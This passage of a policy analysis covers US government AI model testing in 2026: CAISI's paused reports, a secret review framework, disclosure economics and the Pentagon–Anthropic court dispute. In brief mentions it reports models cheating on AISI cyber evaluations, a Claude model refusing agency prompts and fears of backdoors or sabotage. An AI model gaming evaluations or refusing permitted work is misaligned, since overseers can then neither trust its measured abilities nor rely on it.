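ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026. Only a handful of reports were public by then, including at least five that are easy to identify. Two are the joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from late 2024, when CAISI still had its earlier name. The other three cover Chinese models. One is CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025. The other two, cited in a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), are reports on DeepSeek's models from September 2025 and May 2026.

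The three reports on Chinese models don't show whether American developers kept their promises. Moonshot and DeepSeek release their models' weights, so CAISI could download and test those models without an agreement. Only the two reports from 2024 show that an American company had handed over an unreleased model, and both predate the agreements of May 2026.

CAISI also reportedly removed documentation about its testing agreements with technology companies. In a letter to the commerce secretary published by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited reports of the removal and asked for the justification. News stories preserve the main points of the May announcement, but a journalist's summary is a poor basis for settling a dispute over exact wording.

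On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the new executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's unnamed sources. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing findings inside the government. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

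The White House did not explain the pause. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The reported reason should have stopped applying in August, when officials finished the framework the order called for, but the reports did not resume. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on 8 November that the unit, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

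Some of CAISSI's work still becomes public. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. One recommended step is to notify the government, ExecutiveGov reported. The same month, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed under a partnership with CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Neither publication contains a CAISSI finding about how well a named model can attack a network, so neither is a return to the model reports.

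The government's statements about models may also be less reliable than they were. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more money and influence. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether either has happened.

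### The Kimi K3 assessment

One report did appear during the pause. CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit for each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

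The joint team also ran Kimi K3 through The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network. The model reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and from this the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access.

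The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal choosing between the publicly available versions might therefore get more help from the less capable Chinese model. The assessment was also preliminary. The team ran only some of its usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and it based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

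This finding is probably the easiest of the US government's 2026 findings for an outsider to check. A university laboratory with the weights and enough computing power can run the same public benchmark and compare scores. The simulated network is harder to reproduce because UK AISI built it for its own use. Checking the finding would not show whether a developer kept a disclosure commitment, because Moonshot had no publicly known testing agreement with CAISI.

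Officials may have allowed the report because of its subject. It revealed no American company's secrets and showed American models in the lead. It also had a British co-publisher. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest work on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study both and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

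### A framework only participants can read

Executive Order 14409 classified the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the voluntary framework for how companies and officials should work together. Many people outside the process therefore expected to read the framework.

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by its deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The official added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Staff briefed companies the next day, and three sources said the White House did not plan to release the text (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September.

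Accounts conflict even on who had seen the text before the briefing. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the draft changed a lot before it was final.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the best public account of the framework's contents, drawing on unnamed sources and other news reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but someone familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are expected to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's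 employees might face limits on using it.

That last provision could matter a great deal, because developers often use a new model internally for weeks before releasing it. Restricting staff use would slow the developer's work and reduce the chance that the model escapes. Outsiders can't tell how strict the restriction is, or whether the final text includes it.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, although sources told Axios that officials had discussed them. If they are excluded, the review does not cover the Chinese models that most worry US officials. The framework also leaves American open-weight developers unsure whether they could submit a model.

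The secrecy makes the order's most specific term hard to check. In the order, the government's access of up to 30 days comes before the release to other trusted partners, but press accounts of the framework describe it only as coming before release, which could be weeks apart from the partner release. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell which date the companies are working to, who counts as a trusted partner, or whether an allied government could be one.

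### The argument over secrecy

The administration has offered little public defence of its decision, and Forlini wrote that its reasons were unclear. There are still serious arguments for keeping some of this material secret. A detailed report could show attackers which model is best at a particular kind of break-in, or describe a technique that works against unpatched systems. Developers could also train their models to pass any test they had seen. Companies may show officials more, such as an unreleased model without its safeguards, if they trust that rivals won't read about it.

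Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted part of this. He wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, supporting the NSA's role and asking that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers build on published evaluations, and that businesses had learned about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models from CAISI's work.

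Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August and asked for answers by 1 September. His letter was mainly about CAISI's lack of a permanent director and Chinese propaganda, but he also asked why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing its assessment reports and what they would do about the dangers found in the Kimi K3 test. Whatever replies the two men received, the reports had not returned by November.

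The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed the secrecy. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argued that the purpose of a government evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If nobody can see the criteria, he argued, approvals and rejections may look like political favouritism. Londoño agreed that officials should withhold anything that could help an attacker, but thought they could do so with narrow restrictions and still publish what they mean by "covered model" and "state of the art".

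Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval, which open-weight companies may have no way to obtain. Semafor noted that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a process whose terms it had not read. A large developer that helped with the draft can plan its release around the review, but a small one may not learn the rules until it has a model to sell.

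There are strong arguments for keeping test questions, unrepaired flaws and the details of unreleased models secret, but only weak ones for keeping definitions and dates secret. Officials could wait until a model is on sale, then publish its name, the day they received it and how many days they had it. An attacker would gain almost nothing from this list, but the public could see whether developers were giving the access they had promised.

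British experience also suggests that companies will not stop cooperating if a tester publishes its results. UK AISI has released unflattering results about OpenAI's models and later tested new ones with their safeguards disabled. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but reportedly because of an American request, not anything the institute had published.

A compromise would be to let outsiders check the classified tests without publishing them. The NSA both helps set the standard for covered models and applies it, with no outside validation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, and having NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from AI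 developers, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the government.

### Three accounts of GPT-6 Astra

A reader can compare OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra with published results from UK AISI and from a private tester. The accounts support one another on some points and cannot be compared on others.

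OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI all describe GPT-6 Astra as much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability and Sol below it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, used challenges involving real software and hardware. It found that success rose from 17% to 39% on the hard challenges and from 14% to 63% on the easy ones. On UK AISI's Zero Energy network, Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol never succeeded.

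The size of the gain is less clear. Someone who read only the Zero Energy results might think Astra could defeat almost anything, but neither model solved any of Irregular's "Elite" challenges. The two outside reports make OpenAI's Critical classification plausible, but neither applied the company's definition.

UK AISI's report was especially useful because it disclosed the conditions of its test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the institute had switched off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the most recent security patches, and no human defenders were watching. The models' one narrow goal was to recover an administrator's scrambled password. A hospital's security staff can compare those conditions with their own network to decide how worried to be.

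OpenAI's main claim about safeguards is much harder to confirm. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests on the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The British cyber tests can't confirm or contradict Astra's figure because the testers had disabled the safeguards. An outsider could try similar requests on the public version, but OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so two testers might get different results.

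Even careful testers can get different scores for the same model. In July the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Another of its studies showed that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. A developer and a government could therefore honestly report different results. The institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, which makes it easier to tell whether a difference comes from the model or the test set-up.

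The British publications do confirm one promise. On 7 August OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra, and UK AISI's September report shows that at least one agency had the model before the public did. No comparable American report exists, so outsiders must rely on what the company or officials choose to say about whether CAISI or the NSA tested Astra.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from two years of testing. These results help governments and businesses plan for what models may soon be able to do. But because they are pooled across many models, they can't show whether a particular company handed over a particular model on time.

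### Studies that score companies

Several groups have tried to measure whether developers keep their promises overall. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had done what it promised.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This matters for cyberattacks because a thief who copies a capable model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards.

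A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company might protect its model weights very well but not explain how, because a description could help a thief. Similarly, a company that secretly briefed officials every week could score lower on sharing information with governments than one that published a single blog post about a meeting. The study is therefore better evidence of how little the public can check than of how often companies break their promises.

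The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores companies on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index counts only public disclosures, so a detailed report to a government wouldn't count if the public couldn't see it.

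In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades each company using public documents and the company's answers to a survey. In the winter 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall. The index can criticise a weak promise as well as a broken one, as it did in summer 2026 when it advised OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities about dangerous models. This makes the grades harder to interpret, because a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade for promising too little.

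All three methods rely on what companies choose to reveal. None can show whether a particular test result reached a particular agency. To find out, a researcher would need the agency's records or a company's internal records. The Illinois audits will be the first in the United States to give an outsider a legal right to see some of those company records.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The group said OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at the High level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or acting against instructions,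 and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

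The critics found this unconvincing because the framework, as they read it, did not contain the condition OpenAI relied on. OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had used indirect measures instead. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after it has built the model, the duty to follow a framework constrains it much less. But a court would probably hesitate to fine a company for a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence, and the best remedy may be to word the framework more clearly.

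The dispute could begin only because the framework and the system card were both public. The Midas Project compared them and found what it considered a mismatch, but it could not go much further because the evidence on autonomy was internal to OpenAI. Only California's attorney general can sue under the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time, and no public ruling appears to have settled the matter since.

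OpenAI has had a separate framework for its legal duties since May, so a similar accusation about a later model would probably have to be based on that document instead of the Preparedness Framework.

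## How disclosure affects trust between developers and governments

The Midas Project could check OpenAI only against the company's public documents. A government can ask for more, but testing a model takes expert staff, computing power and weeks of access. Officials therefore often have to decide whether to trust a company's account without checking it themselves.

Trust differs from goodwill, which means wanting the other party to do well. A tenant can dislike her landlord and still believe his gas safety certificate, and an official who admires a company may still insist on testing its model.

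Developers have to trust governments too. A company that hands over an unreleased model can't inspect the NSA's security or watch what officials do with their findings. It relies on officials' promises to protect the model and use the tests for the stated purpose.

### Why silence can be bad news

Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose even bad news without any law requiring it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers at no cost. The seller can stay silent but can't lie without being caught. Buyers know this, so they read silence as bad news, and every seller except the one with the worst product has a reason to disclose.

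Suppose an AI model has one of four equally likely risk levels, from 1 (the safest) to 4. Its developer knows the level, can prove it, and wants officials to think the risk is low. If every developer stays silent, officials assume the average, 2.5. Developers at levels 1 and 2 can improve on that by proving their level, so they disclose it. The silent group then contains only levels 3 and 4, and its average rises to 3.5, so developers at level 3 disclose theirs too. Only developers at level 4 stay silent, and officials correctly assume that a silent developer's model is at level 4.

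In practice, proving a result takes staff time, may delay a release and risks a leak. Suppose these costs are as bad for the developer as a rise of 0.6 in the risk level officials assign to it. Starting again from complete silence, the process stops earlier:

| Silent developers | Risk officials assume | Safest silent developer's total if it speaks | Does it speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | Yes |
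| Levels 2 to 4 | 3 | 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 | Yes |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 | No |

The developers of the level 3 and level 4 models both stay silent. Officials then overestimate the level 3 model's risk by half a level and make the dangerous mistake of underestimating the level 4 model's risk by the same amount.

What officials expect also matters. If they had assumed from the start that any silent developer was at level 4, a developer at level 3 would have disclosed, because 3.6 is still better than 4. A government known for reading silence harshly may therefore learn more, if the cost of disclosure is low enough. At a cost above 1, a developer at level 3 would stay silent whatever officials assumed.

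### Where the theorem fails

The result depends on officials being able to check claims, or on someone punishing false ones. Otherwise, a developer with a level 4 model can claim level 1 as easily as any other developer. Officials then have no reason to believe any of the claims, so they go back to assuming 2.5 for everyone, and a company with a safe model can't show that it is different. A penalty for lying can partly replace a check, which is one use of the rules against false statements in California and the EU.

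The theorem also assumes that developers know what their models can do. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Suppose four developers have tested their models and found risk levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while four others have not tested theirs, which average 2.5. If the developers at levels 1 and 2 disclose their results, the six silent developers have an average risk of (4 × 2.5 + 3 + 4) ÷ 6, or about 2.83. The developer at level 3 therefore looks safer by staying silent, even though disclosure is free. The developer at level 4 benefits more, because officials think its model is only slightly riskier than average.

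This problem is serious for cyber capability because developers often learn late what their models can do, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. A company may also decide not to run a difficult hacking test, and it can then truthfully tell officials that it has no result to report.

A developer may want officials to think its model is dangerous, because a model that is good at breaking into networks is also valuable to customers, investors and intelligence agencies. A developer that says nothing could therefore have a weak model, and one whose claims nobody can check has a reason to exaggerate.

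Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how an alarming model can help its developer. The company was still feuding with the Pentagon when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive to his concerns, which helped reopen contact with the company. UK AISI's tests supported much of Anthropic's account, so the company doesn't appear to have invented the danger. But an official who hears a similar claim from another developer should ask what that developer gains if people believe it.

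### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic. The dispute was about military use of the company's Claude models, not cyber disclosures, but it produced an unusually detailed public record of how officials decided whom to believe.

Much of that record is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

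On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

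Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, gave the government's reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He warned that the military would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its contract terms and dealt with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The Pentagon could check for some of these dangers, because it and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before using it. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't alter a delivered model, shut it down or see what the military typed into it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government then backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin wrote that this left only "trust" as a reason for singling out Anthropic.

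The government's remaining worry had some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so a military user always relies on the developer to some extent. But public criticism is poor evidence of a plan to sabotage a model, since a saboteur would have good reason to stay quiet. The Pentagon's conduct didn't suggest much fear of sabotage either. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited. The government had lost goodwill towards Anthropic, but at least some officials were still prepared to rely on its products.

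Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company two to one. Hegseth had used two statutes, and the appeals court was considering the broader one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, whereas the one before Lin refers to an "adversary". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

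The appeals court was more concerned about whether Claude would work when the military needed it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Thayer (2026) similarly defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Such uncertainty is a better reason for distrust than hostile press coverage, because a commander may have no time to work around a refusal. But the evidence for it is thin. Lin described one incident in which Claude refused prompts, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary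 commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk after the company publicly criticised the Pentagon's position. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The order of events fits both explanations, but Lin's is more convincing because she had direct evidence of motive, including Michael's statement that the company's dealings with the press had added to the risk.

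On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

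The dispute did not stop Anthropic from briefing officials on Mythos Preview, a dangerous model, less than six weeks after Trump's order. Other developers may still become more cautious. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. A developer might likewise avoid telling officials about a limitation they would dislike. This is a prediction, and no developer has publicly said that it withheld cyber results for this reason.

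### The changes of leadership at CAISI

A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model also relies on the people who run the centre, and its leadership changed quickly in 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, was director for four days in April. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Commerce Department sources gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying the department had selected another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding.

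If the Post's account is correct, officials distrusted Burns because of his former employer rather than anything he did at CAISI. A government can reasonably worry that a former employee will go easy on a company. But people who have built frontier models are among the best at spotting a weak test or a misleading result. Without them, officials have a harder time checking a developer's claims and must take more on trust.

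Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's spokesperson gave no reason, while a department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna wrote in one paragraph that Fall had resigned and in another cited reports that the White House had ousted him. Fall left less than three weeks after Anthropic's models came back online, but no public evidence links the two events.

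CAISI's lack of influence may have damaged developers' trust more than the change of directors. Transformer reports that Fall's office seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the Fable 5 directive took it offline, and that the evaluation appears to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest between senior officials, advisers and business leaders. If so, a developer could satisfy the government's experts and still not know what the government would do.

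Even so, CAISI continued to test models through these changes. That doesn't prove developers still trusted it, since a developer may have cooperated either because it trusted the staff or because it feared the consequences of refusing.

### What officials asked for after a disclosure

If officials learn that a company has told them too little or too late, they will probably want more checks next time. There is little evidence that this has happened, because officials seldom explain their demands in public. None appears to have said that a developer's late or partial report of a cyber capability led directly to a stricter request.

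The closest American example is the talks over Fable 5. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an unnamed US official says that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA replied that the changes weren't good enough and asked for more, which the company made. As the official described it, the agencies objected to the quality of the fix, not to when Anthropic had reported the problem.

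That account seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that CAISI had praised both the old and the new safeguards. Both could be true if CAISI thought highly of the safeguards overall but still wanted Anthropic to close one gap. Each source had a reason to favor its own version, and CAISI has not published a report that would settle the question.

The US official also told Axios that, after Amazon complained, the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The government may have done so because it no longer trusted Anthropic, but careful officials would want to test such a serious claim whoever made it.

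The Australian government began to consider compulsory reporting after OpenAI gave late notice of the Medicare breach. This is the clearest case of officials considering a stricter rule after a slow disclosure, but the breach might have prompted the same review even if OpenAI had reported it promptly.

Michael's memo is one of the few documents in which an official directly explains how a company's communications affected his view of it. He complained that Anthropic had talked to the press during private negotiations, not that it had told the Pentagon too little. A developer could conclude that officials value discretion more than openness. Other government demands had little to do with how candid companies had been. For instance, when the White House asked for US tests before British ones, a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first.

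### Confidential, public and compulsory disclosure

Supporters of confidential cooperation can argue that it makes disclosure less burdensome. In the four-level example, a developer at level 3 stayed silent because disclosure carried a burden of 0.6. If secrecy reduced that burden to 0.3, the developer's total would be 3.3, less than the 3.5 that officials assumed for silent companies, and it would disclose. Officials would then know which developer was at level 4. Secrecy also hides unrepaired flaws, such as the undisclosed encryption weaknesses, from attackers.

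Secrecy makes officials' judgements hard to check. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached Bessent privately, and many outside experts could dispute it only after the models had gone offline. Defenders of confidentiality can reply that officials could keep a warning secret from attackers and still show it to the company concerned and a few independent experts with security clearances before acting on it. This would have suited the Fable 5 case well, but unless a law required it, it would depend on officials choosing to slow down.

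Public reporting lets many people share the work of checking. A university laboratory may find a flaw in a test that an overworked agency missed, and a published result remains available when a director leaves. Public reporting can also help people check a government's claims. For months the Pentagon described Anthropic as a threat to national security. When the lawsuit forced the government to file its evidence, anyone could see that its whole rationale was in Michael's four pages, and the claim about backdoors soon fell away.

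Publication can also discourage companies from testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer that finds one and publishes the result may alarm its customers and help attackers, while a rival that never ran the test has nothing to report. Advocates of public reporting can partly answer this objection by proposing that companies delay publication until a flaw has a patch, and that they all report the same categories of result so that a candid company doesn't stand out. But neither measure gives a company a reason to run a test it would rather avoid.

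A law can require developers to test their models as well as report on them, as the EU does for models with systemic risk. This deals with Dye's problem more directly than a promise can, because a company that didn't test its model would be breaking the law. Legal duties also depend less on goodwill, because developers have to file the same report whether they criticise or praise the government, and officials can't ask for less from a company they like.

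A law can protect developers from officials too, if courts enforce it. The statute before Lin required Hegseth to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. She found nothing in the record about which measures the Pentagon had considered and ruled that its procedural errors mattered. Under the other statute, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory procedures but called the error harmless. A developer deciding how much to tell the government would get little comfort from procedural protections if courts treat violations as harmless.

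The main objection to penalties is that they make companies defensive. Lawyers may cut reports to the legal minimum, and engineers who would once have called an official about a tentative concern may wait until they are sure. The best response is for governments to punish companies for concealing findings, not for the findings themselves, and to accept short early reports that companies can later correct without a fine. Officials would still need the power to delay a dangerous release.

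A developer's incentive to disclose also depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose that hiding a test result would save a developer $20 million by avoiding a delayed launch, and that it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation gives an expected penalty of $100,000, so on money alone the company would gain by hiding the result. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum of €300 million gives an expected penalty of €30 million, which is more than the company would save. A regulator that rarely catches anyone therefore needs either large fines or audits or inspections that make concealment much harder.
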